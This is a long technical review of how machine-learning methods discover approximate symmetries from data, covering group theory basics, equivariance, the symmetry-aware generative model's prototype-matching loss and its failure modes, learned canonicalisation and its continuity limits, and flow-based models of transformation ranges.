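# Learning approximate symmetries from data, and whether it improves generalisation

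## What it means for data to have a symmetry

Symmetry learning, or symmetry discovery, is the branch of machine learning that uses examples to find which changes to an input leave its meaning the same. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a shift of ten pixels to the left, and a molecule has the same energy in any orientation. A neural network with such a symmetry built in does not have to learn it separately for every position and angle, which is why engineers have built symmetries in by hand for decades. Symmetry learning deals with the harder case where nobody knows the right symmetries beforehand, or where they hold only approximately.

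Handwritten digits are the usual example. MNIST is a standard dataset of greyscale pictures of digits, 28 pixels by 28, each labelled with its digit, from 0 to 9. The digits are roughly upright, though their slant varies with the writer. Researchers make a second dataset, rotated MNIST, by rotating each picture through a random angle. A 3 on its side is still a 3, so a good classifier should label it as one.

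### Groups and orbits

The mathematics of symmetry starts with groups, which *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) introduces through the four rotations of a square, C₄ = {0°, 90°, 180°, 270°}. Performing any two of these in a row gives another of the four. The bracketing does not matter, so (a∘b)∘c = a∘(b∘c). One element, 0°, does nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it, as 270° undoes 90°. Any set of transformations with these properties is a group. All rotations of the plane form a group, and so do all shifts. Rotations of at most 30° do not, because two turns of 20° make a turn of 40°. This causes trouble in practice because real data mostly contain limited ranges of transformations.

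A group action specifies what each element g does to a piece of data x, and the result is written g·x. It must satisfy e·x = x, where e is the do-nothing element, and (g∘a)·x = g·(a·x). For a picture f, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write the action as [L_g f](p) = f(g⁻¹p). If g is a rotation, the brightness of the rotated picture at point p is the brightness of the original at g⁻¹p, the point that the rotation carries to p.

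The orbit of x is everything the action can turn it into:

Orb(x) = {g·x | g ∈ G}.

The orbit of a handwritten 3 under C₄ contains four pictures, and its orbit under all rotations is a continuous loop of pictures. Any two orbits of a group are either identical or have no members in common. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (Allingham, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with horizontal shifts of a point in the plane. The orbits are the horizontal lines, since a shift can move a point anywhere along its own line but never off it. We can therefore choose one member of each orbit as its prototype, and two inputs share a prototype exactly when some transformation in the group turns one into the other.

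### How a matrix generates every rotation

C₄ is a short list, but nobody can list all rotations. A generator packs them into one matrix. Take the 2×2 matrix J with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which sends the point (x, y) to (−y, x), a quarter turn. The exponential of a matrix is the same infinite series as for a number:

exp(θJ) = I + θJ + θ²J²/2! + θ³J³/3! + …

Here I is the identity matrix. Two quarter turns reverse every arrow, so J² = −I, and from there J³ = −J, J⁴ = I and the cycle repeats. Collecting the terms gives

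exp(θJ) = (1 − θ²/2! + θ⁴/4! − …) I + (θ − θ³/3! + …) J = cos θ · I + sin θ · J,

which is the matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), the rotation by θ. The number θ sets how far to turn and J sets what kind of motion it is. For a very small θ the series is nearly I + θJ, so J describes the first instant of the motion and the exponential carries it on.

Other motions have other generators. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) uses six for flat images: horizontal shift, vertical shift, rotation, scaling along each axis, and shear. (Shifts need a 3×3 matrix, because no 2×2 matrix moves the origin.) The exponential is convenient because a learning algorithm can adjust the entries of a generator in small steps, as it adjusts any other weight. However, *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) points out that exponentials produce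 only transformations that connect smoothly to doing nothing, which excludes mirror reflections.

### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant when transforming the input does not change the output: f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x. A digit classifier on rotated MNIST should come close to this. A function is equivariant when the output changes to match:

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

A network that traces the outline of a digit should be equivariant, because the outline should turn when the picture does. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged.

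Cohen and Welling argue that the inner layers of a network should be equivariant even when the final output is invariant. If an early layer detects a loop and a tail but discards their positions and orientations, later layers cannot determine whether the two are arranged correctly.

### Symmetry of the labels and symmetry of the data

People use "the data are symmetric" to mean two different things. Label symmetry means that transforming an input leaves its correct answer unchanged, or changes it in a known way. Distributional symmetry means that an input x and its transformed copies g·x are equally likely to occur, so p(x) = p(g·x). *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts baseballs, which appear in photographs at any angle, with coffee mugs, which usually appear with the handle at the side. An upside-down mug is still a mug, so mugs have label symmetry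 under rotation but not distributional symmetry.

In the reverse case, the data are perfectly symmetric but the labels are not. An example is a set of digits rotated so that every angle is equally likely, with each digit labelled as the right way up or upside down. A 90° clockwise turn takes a digit leaning 60° to the left to 30° on the right, still the right way up, but turns a digit already leaning 30° to the right upside down. The turn therefore has no fixed effect on the label. Benton and colleagues built a task of this kind from two video-game characters, with a label that depends on the character and on which half of the circle it points into.

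The symmetry depends on the task as much as on the images. If the task is to predict an object's angle, rotating the image changes the correct output by the same angle, which is called equivariance. A rotation-invariant network can't do this task because its output is the same however the image is rotated.

Distributional symmetry can be measured without labels. Lawrence and colleagues randomly transform half of a dataset and train a small network to tell the transformed half from the untouched half. If the data are already symmetric, the network can do no better than 50% accuracy. If every digit were upright and the transformations were the four rotations in C₄, the best possible accuracy would be 87.5%, because a quarter of the transformed digits would be rotated by 0°. In tests with three-dimensional rotations, several standard datasets of molecules and object shapes were all far from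 uniform.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases by whether a transformed input resembles anything in the data and, if so, whether it keeps its label. Rotating digits by 180 degrees illustrates all three. A rotated 0 still looks like a 0, so invariance is correct there. A rotated 6 looks like a 9, which has a different label, so invariance is incorrect. A rotated 4 resembles nothing in the data, so invariance is extrinsic, meaning that no example confirms or contradicts it.

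### How a symmetry can be approximate

A symmetry often holds over only part of a group, and is then called a partial symmetry. Allingham and colleagues suggest that handwritten 3s might vary by about 40° either side of upright. *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization* (2021) reports a method that learned rotations of up to 0.31 radians (roughly 18°) from ordinary MNIST and all rotations from rotated MNIST. There is no reason to expect the 40° and 18° figures to agree, because the first illustrates how people write and the second is the range that helped a classifier.

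The range can also differ between classes. In *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (2023), a model trained on five of the digits learned nearly full rotation for 0, 1 and 5, but only about 90° either way for 6 and 9. This limit makes sense because a 6 turned further than 90° is closer to an upright 9 than to an upright 6. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) used training sets in which some classes were rotated less than others. The learned ranges were mostly smaller for those classes, but larger than the ranges in the data, presumably because an image can be rotated further than the training examples were without changing its label.

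The digits 6 and 9 are also the standard example of the risk of assuming too much symmetry. Suppose rotating the picture of a 6 by half a turn gives exactly the picture of a 9. If g is that half turn, an invariant classifier has f(g·x) = f(x), so it must give both pictures the same label. More training data cannot help, because the pictures differ only in orientation, which the classifier ignores. A network with no symmetry built in could use orientation to tell them apart.

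Researchers disagree about how well this describes real handwriting. Wang and colleagues (2023) classify the 6 as a failure of label symmetry. Lawrence and colleagues treat 6 and 9 as different shapes that look alike, so the distributional symmetry fails instead, and they cite the high accuracy with which networks separate the two. Results on rotated MNIST support their view. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the digits, so if random rotation made them indistinguishable, any classifier would get around half of them wrong, for an overall error near 10%. Cohen and Welling's network had an error of 2.28%. Some feature of the pen strokes must therefore still distinguish the two digits after rotation, although none would in a typeface where the 9 is just an upside-down 6.

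Noise and measurement make a symmetry approximate even when the underlying law is exactly symmetric. A digit rotated by 17° no longer lines up with the pixel grid, so software has to blend neighbouring values, and rotating the image back does not quite restore the original. A shift can also lose part of a digit by pushing it past the edge of the image.

Sometimes a physical system lacks a symmetry that its idealised equations have. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, give the example of heat spreading through a metal plate. The heat equation has no preferred direction, but a plate of slightly uneven thickness or composition does, so the pattern of heat is slightly lopsided. Turbulent flow also obeys symmetric equations, but a boundary or an outside force can break the symmetry.

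To put a number on such departures, the same paper defines the equivariance error of a function as the largest gap, over all inputs and transformations, between the output on a transformed input and the correctly transformed output:

‖f‖_EE = sup over x, g of ‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖.

An equivariance error of zero means exact equivariance. The definition applies to both a trained network and the true relation in the world, so we can compare how far each departs from symmetry. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the divergence between a classifier's predicted probabilities before and after a transformation, whereas the definition above takes the worst case. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) defines the error through the training loss, on the grounds that comparing outputs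 alone captures only part of the effect. Equivariance errors from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

### Building a symmetry in by hand

One way to hand-code a symmetry is to build it into the architecture. An ordinary convolutional network slides a small filter over the picture and records the response at each position. Because it uses the same filter everywhere, shifting the digit also shifts the map of responses, apart from effects at the edges. This does not hold for rotation. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated picture gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way and then rotating the response. So unless the network also has rotated copies of the filter, its response to a sideways 3 is generally not a rotated copy of its response to an upright 3.

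Their group convolution supplies the copies. It replaces the sliding position with a group element g:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where f is the picture, ψ the filter and y runs over the pixels. With shifts and quarter turns as the group, each filter produces four response maps, one per orientation, from a single set of weights. Turn the picture by 90° and each map turns by 90° and moves to the next place in the cycle of four. Later layers apply filters to the whole set of four, and the property passes up through the network. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), which applies the design to microscope images of tissue, describes the last step: a pooling layer merges the orientations, giving an invariant output for classification or a map that turns with the image for segmentation.

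The designer has to name the group and know how it acts on both the input and the answer. Rotations of up to 30° do not form a group, so this construction cannot represent a symmetry limited to that range. A network built for eight rotations, such as the one in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025), is exactly equivariant at multiples of 45° and only approximately equivariant in between.

Augmentation, the other route, changes the training data instead of the architecture. Each time a 3 comes up in training, the software rotates it by a random angle and keeps the label "3". The network learns the symmetry from a finite number of examples, so the result is approximate. Augmentation works with any network and any range of angles, and it has become more common recently, even in the sciences. Santos-Escriche and colleagues (2026) cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structure,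 whose third version dropped the strict architectural equivariance of the second in favour of augmentation.

Data augmentation still needs a person to choose the transformations, set their range and specify what happens to the label. If the range is too narrow, the training data leaves out digits that will appear later. If it is too wide, the network is trained on upside-down 6s labelled "6". When researchers build the symmetry into the data themselves, they can augment with exactly the right transformations. This is called oracle augmentation, and it is the reference for discovery methods, which are not given the correct transformations.

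### What there is to learn

Methods that learn symmetries from data, instead of having a person specify them, can have different goals. A method may try to find which transformations are symmetries, for instance by learning the entries of a generator. It may try to find how far they extend, such as whether digits can be rotated by up to 18° or through the whole circle, and whether this holds for all digits or only some. Or it may try to produce a predictor that respects them.

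Gabel, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Lie Group Symmetry Transformations with Neural Networks*, learn both the transformation and its extent from pairs of digit images in which one is a transformed copy of the other. The exponential depends only on the product of angle and generator, so doubling the generator and halving every angle fits the data equally well. Their method therefore recovers the shape of the distribution of angles but not its scale. Most other methods, including Allingham and colleagues' model, start from a broad set of transformations that a person supplies, such as all rotations and shifts, and learn how much of that set the data support.

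Recovering a symmetry from data does not by itself produce a classifier. Someone who has recovered the rotation generator from unlabelled digits still has to train a second network that uses it, and still does not know that 6s should not be rotated past 90°. A network trained with augmentation may handle sideways 3s very well, but nobody can tell from its weights which symmetry it has learned. LieAugmenter learns both the generators and the predictor in a single training run.

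## Learning a prototype by matching transformed copies

The symmetry-aware generative model (SGM) of Allingham and colleagues treats each image as a transformed copy of a prototype. A person supplies the candidate transformations. One network first learns to find the prototype behind each image, and a second network then learns how often each transformation occurs. The first network trains without labels, and nobody specifies which way up a digit belongs.

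In symbols, x = T_η(x̂), where x̂ is the prototype and η is a list of numbers that specifies the transformation. For flat images, the five numbers are horizontal shift, vertical shift, rotation, and scaling along each axis. Each number multiplies its own generator, and the transformation is the exponential of the sum. For colours, the three numbers are hue, saturation and brightness.

### The matching loss

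The network f takes an image x and outputs an estimate of η. Undoing that transformation gives a candidate prototype, T⁻¹_{f(x)}(x). A real prototype has to be the same for the whole orbit, so f must satisfy

T⁻¹_{f(x)}(x) = T⁻¹_{f(x′)}(x′) for every x′ in the orbit of x.

Training works towards this one pair at a time. The software draws random parameters η_rnd and applies them to x, which gives a copy x_rnd. It runs the network on both images, undoes both inferred transformations and compares the results pixel by pixel. The direct form of the loss is

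‖T⁻¹_{f(x_rnd)}(x_rnd) − T⁻¹_{f(x)}(x)‖².

Allingham and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 5 that leans 30° clockwise. A random turn of 50° produces a copy leaning 80°. If the network outputs 30° for the original and 80° for the copy, rotating each image back by its output angle gives two upright 5s, so the loss is zero.

The loss they actually train with is slightly different:

‖T_{f(x)} ∘ T⁻¹_{f(x_rnd)}(x_rnd) − x‖².

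Turning the copy back by 80° and then forward by 30° should now make it match the original. The two turns equal one anticlockwise turn of 50°, which the software can compute by multiplying two small matrices before it changes any pixels.

The saving matters because each change to the pixels blends neighbouring values and so blurs the picture. *SEE* (2017), a paper on reading text in photographs, gives a common formula for the value at a point (u, v) between pixels:

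Σ_h Σ_w I_hw · max(0, 1 − |u − h|) · max(0, 1 − |v − w|),

where I_hw is the brightness of the pixel at (h, w). Only the pixels immediately around the point contribute. Halfway between a black pixel (0) and a white one (1) the result is 0.5, so a crisp edge turns grey, and a second pass spreads the grey further. For digits, Allingham and colleagues use a smoother formula with more neighbours, but it still loses detail. The direct loss resamples pixels three times, once to make the copy and once to undo each transformation. The composed loss does so twice and leaves the original untouched. Less of the remaining mismatch is then blur, which no choice of angles could remove.

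Comparing the inferred parameters instead of the images would avoid most of the resampling. Allingham and colleagues tried this on fully rotated MNIST digits, and the mean squared error between images rose from 0.239 to 0.357, although the error in the angles fell from 0.97 to 0.47. They prefer to compare images because different angles can give the same image. A square turned by 90° looks unchanged, but a loss on angles would still penalise the network for the difference.

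### Zero loss on data with no rotations

Let x = T_a(u), where u is an upright 5 and a is the angle at which x leans. If the network always outputs the true angle plus a constant c, it outputs a + c for x, and undoing that rotation gives T_{−c}(u), a 5 that leans by −c. Rotating x by a random angle r gives a copy that leans by a + r. The network outputs a + r + c for this copy, and undoing that rotation also gives T_{−c}(u). The two prototypes are the same, so the direct loss is zero. In the composed loss, the total rotation is (a + c) − (a + r + c) = −r, so the constant cancels there too.

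With c = 40°, every 5 has a prototype tilted 40° from upright, and the loss does not penalise this. The constant can also differ between orbits, so 5s may be tilted by a different angle from 7s. In *RECON*, Urbano, Romero and colleagues (2025) show rows of digits whose SGM prototypes have arbitrary orientations, and their method corrects the tilt afterwards.

If every 5 in the dataset is upright, so that a = 0 throughout, the network outputs c for each original and r + c for each copy, and the loss is zero. The same network also has zero loss on a dataset in which all angles are equally common. The loss therefore can't be used to tell whether the data contain rotations, because the training software makes the rotated copies itself, whatever the data look like.

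Prototype matching learns how to undo the candidate transformations, but does not by itself identify which of them the data contain. The distribution of inferred angles over the real examples shows this. The angles all equal c for the upright 5s and are spread around the circle for the rotated ones. The SGM's second stage learns this distribution. One of Allingham and colleagues' test sets, a version of the dSprites dataset of simple white shapes, contains hearts that are never rotated, but the first stage still trained on hearts rotated through every angle.

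Matching also ignores whether a transformation preserves the label. A 9 that is exactly an upside-down 6 must share the 6's prototype, even though, as Allingham and colleagues concede, a person writing the two digits is unlikely to have the same shape in mind. In one of their examples, the model treats a 7 as a 2.

For the SGM, the random transformations have to cover the whole orbit, including rotations that change the label or produce upside-down 2s, which people don't write. Suppose the data are 2s leaning up to 30° either way, and training only on rotations that keep the label leaves the network partly invariant. It may then map the left-leaning 2s to one prototype and the right-leaning ones to another, and the angles measured from each prototype would no longer describe how 2s vary in the data.

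### How the first stage fails

The easiest way for the network to make the two prototypes match is to output a shift large enough to push the digit out of the frame. Both prototypes are then blank, and the direct loss is zero. The composed loss compares its result with the original image, so a blank result would give a high loss. But the cancelling constant still allows blank prototypes. If the network includes the same large shift in both outputs, the shifts cancel when the matrices multiply, and the composed loss is zero even though each prototype is blank.

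One remedy is an extra term, the invertibility loss, which measures how well an image survives a round trip:

mean squared error between x and T⁻¹_{f(x)}(T_{f(x)}(x)).

Here the software has to produce the intermediate picture, so a digit that moves out of the frame is lost. The formula applies the inferred transformation forwards first, whereas the prototype comes from applying it backwards. If a shift moves a centred digit out of the frame in one direction, it also does so in the other, but this may not be true for a digit near an edge. On MNIST, Allingham and colleagues give this term a weight of 0.1.

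Another remedy is to bound the parameters by passing the network's outputs through a function that squashes them into a fixed range. The paper does this for dSprites, galaxy photographs and colours. Colours need bounds because darkening both images to black would make them match, just as shifting both out of view would. On coloured digits, the bounds keep the brightness multiplier between about 0.6 and 1.7.

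Some training runs still produced empty prototypes, no matter how heavily the invertibility loss was weighted. Blurring the images slightly during the first 1% of training steps was enough to prevent this. The paper does not explain why blurring helps. Presumably blurred digits overlap even when badly misaligned, so small corrections to the angle or shift reduce the loss from the start of training.

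An earlier version of the model used no matching and instead made an autoencoder's encoder invariant by averaging the codes of many transformed copies. This worked when rotation was the only transformation. When shifts and scalings were added, the prototypes and reconstructions became circles and rings of various sizes, which look the same at every angle but no longer show which digit they came from.

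Images with content right up to the edge cause a different problem. The PatchCamelyon tissue images have no empty margin, so rotating one by 45° cuts off its corners and leaves gaps elsewhere. Some prototypes were still rotated about 45° from the originals, and images resampled from the model had edge artefacts that the real images lack. Allingham and colleagues suggest restricting the candidates to a short list of rotations in such cases, which requires knowing more about the data beforehand.

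Even a successful run is inexact. A perfect network should infer no further change when given its own prototype, whatever the constant c, because the prototype leans by −c and the network adds c to that, giving zero. Allingham and colleagues repeatedly fed each prototype back in as if it were a new image. The inferred transformations shrank sharply after the first step, then levelled off at around 5% of their initial size. The authors suggest that a network with invariance built in might do better. Using more random copies per image lowered the matching error from 0.098 with one copy to 0.084 with five, but the error was no lower with ten or thirty.

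### Other routes to a prototype

Networks that straighten their own input predate the SGM. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) describes a module with three parts. A localisation network takes the input and outputs transformation parameters, a grid generator computes where in the input each output pixel should come from, and a sampler reads the values there. The SGM transforms its images in the same way but is trained differently. As *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Sequential Spatial Transformer Networks* (2021) explains, a spatial transformer learns through the classification loss. It will straighten a digit if that helps the classifier, but nothing requires two rotated copies of a 5 to come out at the same angle, so they may not share a prototype.

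Winter, Bertolini and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations*, build the agreement into the architecture. Their model is an autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. The encoder E is invariant by construction, so all rotations of a 5 have exactly the same code, and the decoder D must turn that code into the same picture each time. That picture is the prototype. Since it has lost the input's orientation, a third network ψ estimates the missing transformation, and all three train together on the loss

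d(ψ(x)·D(E(x)), x),

where d measures the difference between two inputs. The reconstruction has to match the input after ψ has turned the prototype into place.

To keep ψ equivariant, Winter and colleagues split it into an equivariant network that outputs a direction and a fixed formula that converts the direction into a group element. In the plane, the direction is a unit vector (p, q), which gives the rotation matrix with rows (p, −q) and (q, p). In three dimensions, the object could still spin around a single vector, so the network outputs two perpendicular vectors, and their cross product gives a third. For reorderings of a list, the network outputs one number per item, and sorting the numbers gives the permutation.

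This loss has the same limitation as the SGM's. The orientations in the data do not affect it, so a low loss is no evidence of rotated data. Winter and colleagues present this insensitivity as an advantage, and it is one for learning a prototype. The prototype's orientation is again arbitrary, and they note that a different initialisation gives a different one. Urbano and Romero (2024), in *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries*, add a loss term that pulls the prototype's orientation towards the middle of the range found in the data.

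The autoencoder's invariance is exact in principle, but it requires an architecture that is invariant to the group. Allingham and colleagues say that no such architecture is known for many transformations, including the ones they use, so they train an ordinary network to approximate one. The SGM's prototype is a transformed copy of the input, while the autoencoder's is a reconstruction that may have lost detail in compression.

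Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, start from the predictor. Suppose an ordinary network p, with no symmetry built in, already does the task well for inputs in a standard pose. A second network c estimates the pose of x as a group element. The combined function turns the input to its prototype, applies p, and turns the answer back:

φ(x) = c(x)·p(c(x)⁻¹·x).

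If c is equivariant, so that c(g·x) = g c(x), then φ is equivariant whatever p may be:

φ(g·x) = g c(x)·p(c(x)⁻¹g⁻¹g·x) = g·φ(x).

Classification doesn't need the final turn, because a label has no orientation. Kaba and colleagues train c together with the predictor, so the task determines which pose becomes standard.

Only c needs to be equivariant, and it can be much smaller than p. For a finite group, c can be built from an ordinary network. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) makes every transformed copy of the input, runs the same network on each and scores the outputs against a reference vector. With quarter turns, rotating the input by 90° produces the same four copies in a different order, so the same picture scores highest. Rotated inputs therefore lead to exactly the same picture from the first training step, whereas the SGM has to learn this and achieves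 it only approximately. However, the method has to run the network once per group element.

An arbitrary prototype is a practical problem when p is a large network already trained on upright photographs, because p may never have been trained on a dog rotated by 140°. *CP²* (2025) describes a fix from earlier work by Mondal and others, which adds the term −log P(e | x) to the training loss. This term trains c to assign high probability to the do-nothing element e on examples already in their usual pose. Unlike the matching loss, it depends on which orientations the data contain.

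### Why the prototype sometimes has to jump

The equation c(g·x) = g c(x) has no solution for some inputs. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a circle. Rotating the circle doesn't change it, so g·x = x and c(x) = g c(x) for every rotation g, which is impossible unless g does nothing. Kaba and colleagues therefore require c to be correct only up to rotations that leave the input unchanged. For a square, c can be off by 90°, which doesn't change the prototype.

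A more serious difficulty concerns inputs with no symmetry of their own. In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove that for several common groups, no method of choosing prototypes can ensure that a small change to an input always produces a small change to its prototype.

Their simplest case is the real line, shifted by whole numbers. The orbit of 3.7 includes 0.7, 1.7 and 2.7, and the natural prototype is the fractional part, 0.7. This prototype drops from 0.99 to 0 as the input rises from 3.99 to 4. Any other choice of prototype must also jump somewhere. To see why, we can write the prototype of x as x − n(x), where n(x) is a whole number. If the prototype varied continuously, n would too, and a continuous function on the real line that takes only whole-number values is constant. But x and x + 1 share a prototype,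 so n(x + 1) = n(x) + 1, and n can't be constant.

Even for a pair of labelled points rotated in the plane, no rule for choosing a prototype is continuous. One natural rule rotates the pair until the first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. When that point is very close to the centre, a tiny movement can carry it to the other side, which turns the whole prototype through 180°. The proof that every rule has such jumps is topological. Two points in the plane have four coordinates, so pairs of a fixed overall size form a three-dimensional sphere in four-dimensional space. Their orbits form an ordinary two-dimensional sphere. A continuous choice of prototypes would place a copy of the two-dimensional sphere inside the three-dimensional one, where any such copy can be shrunk to a point. Mapping each pair back to its orbit would then shrink the two-dimensional sphere to a point within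 itself, which is impossible.

Dym and colleagues show exactly when a continuous prototype exists for collections of points. For shifts, one always exists, because the first point can be subtracted from all of them. For rotations in d ≥ 2 dimensions, none exists once there are at least d points. For reordering, one exists if the points are single numbers, because they can be sorted, but none exists if they have two or more coordinates.

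The SGM's network has a simpler version of the difficulty, even with a single digit. As a 5 rotates through a full circle, the correct output rises by 360° but the image returns to where it began, so the output must drop by 360° somewhere along the way. An ordinary network is continuous and cannot jump, so it must output wrong angles over some narrow range of orientations. This may account for part of the remaining 5%, though Allingham and colleagues do not test it. Winter and colleagues' network avoids this problem because it outputs a point on a circle.

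Dym and colleagues converted MNIST digits into sets of 100 points in random order and trained a small network to classify them. When the order was left random, accuracy was 25.5%. Sorting the points from left to right raised it to 85.6%, even though this prototype jumps whenever two points swap places. Their own continuous methods reached 88.4% and 88.7%, but only by averaging 25 predictions per digit. With a single prediction, these methods scored about 75%, less than sorting. On this task, a discontinuous prototype is far better than none, and removing the discontinuity adds about three percentage points but takes 25 times the computation at test time. The experiment covers only reordering, so the jumps could affect accuracy quite differently for rotated images.

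### Replies to the impossibility proof

The theorem doesn't apply to the continuous methods in that experiment because they don't use a single prototype. Dym and colleagues average the network's predictions over several poses with unequal weights. For points in the plane, each pose puts a different point on the horizontal axis, and the pose's weight falls to zero as that point nears the centre, where the pose would jump. The weights must be unequal because an equally weighted average over any finite number of poses still has jumps. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) also allows several prototypes per input, though its reason is that some inputs have no single prototype that respects all the required symmetries.

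Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, let the pose depend on the classifier as well as the input. To score an image as a horse, their method turns it to whichever angle makes the horse classifier most confident, and repeats the search for every other class. A slight change to the image may make the best angle jump, but it changes the confidence at every angle only slightly, so the highest confidence does not jump and the output is continuous. In their tests on molecules, proteins and three-dimensional shapes, the method beat augmentation, ordinary canonicalisation and equivariant architectures. But each prediction requires a search, and because the best angle for "horse" may differ from the best angle for "cat", an image no longer has one prototype that a person could inspect.

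*When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) analyses theoretically how jumps affect generalisation. Its upper bound on the gap between training and test error grows with the number of small balls needed to cover all the inputs the predictor may receive. Canonicalisation helps because only the prototypes then need to be covered. The resulting bound ranges from that of an invariant architecture at best to that of a network with no symmetry at worst.

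Sverdlov and colleagues illustrate the worst case with numbers whose sign does not matter. The prototype |t| is continuous and maps 0.5 and −0.5 to the same value. A rule that uses |t| when |t| is above 0.5 and −|t| otherwise sends 0.51 to 0.51 but 0.49 to −0.49. If all the data lie close to 0.5 and −0.5, the prototypes under this rule do too, and canonicalisation gains nothing. This happens only when the data lie right at the jump, and for a finite group the best and worst covering numbers differ at most by a factor of the group's size, which is four for quarter turns. The choice of prototype matters more with large groups. For sets of n points, sorting by the first coordinate gives a covering number that grows exponentially in n, while ordering the points along a Hilbert curve, a path that winds through the whole space, keeps the growth polynomial. They caution that their bounds may not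 be tight.

### Recent versions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 replace the single global pose with local ones. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, contrasts using one frame for a whole molecule with using a separate frame for each local part. Separate frames can capture a group of atoms that recurs at different angles within the same molecule. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) extends learned canonicalisation to local changes of size. *Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization* (2026) applies canonicalisation to generating new molecules, and argues that it helps most when the generating network has no built-in symmetry.

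Roboticists have taken up the idea because the networks that control robots are now often too large to redesign. *Eq.Bot* (2026) turns the camera image to a standard frame, runs an existing control network and turns the resulting movement back. This is Kaba and colleagues' formula applied to a robot arm's movement instead of a label. The frame can be chosen with an equivariant network or by comparing ordinary features with a learned reference, which needs less computation.

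*SAVLA* (2026) identifies the main weakness of this arrangement as the direct effect of pose estimation errors on the prediction. An equivariant architecture avoids this problem because it doesn't need to estimate the pose, but using one would mean redesigning a pretrained network with billions of parameters. *SAVLA* combines the two approaches by canonicalising the image for the large pretrained network and using an equivariant design for the smaller part that outputs the robot's actions.

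## Learning how far each transformation is present

The first stage of the SGM maps each training image to a prototype x̂ and the parameters η that transform the prototype back into the image. In the second stage, another network learns to predict the distribution of η from the prototype alone. If the dataset contains 5s that lean up to 30° either way, the network should learn that 5s are rotated by at most about 30° in either direction.

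The network trains by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the distribution that makes the observed values most probable. With the first network now fixed, the loss for each image is

−log p(η | x̂).

For the leaning 5s, a distribution spread evenly over the whole circle has a density of 1/360 per degree, so the loss is log 360, or about 5.9. Spreading it over only the 60° that the 5s occupy lowers the loss to log 60, or about 4.1. A narrower range would give some of the 5s zero probability and therefore an infinite loss, so the loss is lowest for the tightest distribution that still covers the data.

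Allingham and colleagues don't model the distribution of prototypes, so the SGM doesn't have to learn to generate images from scratch. Given a picture, a user can find its prototype and see how such objects vary in the data. The user can also draw a new η from its distribution and apply it to the prototype to get a new version of the same object.

### Why the distribution has to be flexible

A single bell curve is often the wrong shape. Suppose the data are 8s that lean up to 30° either way, half with the smaller loop on top and half with it at the bottom. If the prototype has the smaller loop on top, half the angles lie within 30° of 0° and the other half within 30° of 180°. On a scale from −180° to 180°, the best-fitting bell curve has a standard deviation of about 117°. It puts about 60% of its probability on tilts between 30° and 150° in either direction, where there are no 8s.

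The SGM uses a normalising flow instead. A flow starts with a random number z from a bell curve and passes it through an increasing function h with adjustable parameters, so that η = h(z). The density of the result is

p(η) = p₀(z) / h′(z),

where p₀ is the density of the bell curve and h′ is the slope of h. Where h is nearly flat, many values of z land close together and the density is high. Where h is steep, the density is low. For the 8s, h can be nearly flat around 0°, climb steeply, and flatten out again near 180°, which gives two peaks with very little between them. The formula gives the exact density, so training can adjust h directly to raise the likelihood.

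In the SGM, h is a chain of splines, which are curves made of short pieces joined together. A network sets their shapes based on the prototype. The flow also lets the distribution of one parameter depend on the values of the others. Allingham and colleagues found strong dependencies between rotation and shift on dSprites, presumably because rotating an image about its centre also moves any shape that is off-centre.

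The distribution has to depend on the prototype because different objects vary in different ways. If 2s and 8s shared one distribution, it would need a peak at 180° for the 8s, and sampling from it would produce upside-down 2s. The distribution also has to depend on the prototype because each prototype's tilt is arbitrary. If the prototype 5 leans by 40° and the prototype 7 by 100°, the inferred angles for 5s and 7s cluster in different places even when both digits vary in the same way.

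### Why a partial symmetry still needs a fully invariant prototype

Many classifiers that learn symmetries, including Benton and colleagues', are designed to be only partly invariant so that they can still distinguish a 6 from a 9. In the SGM, the distribution p(η | x̂) should capture the limit on rotation, but it misses any information about orientation that stays in the prototype.

If the first stage splits 2s that lean up to 30° either way between a left-leaning and a right-leaning prototype, the angles from each prototype cover only 30° instead of 60°. In the extreme case, every picture is its own prototype, every inferred angle is zero, and the model learns no rotation for 2s.

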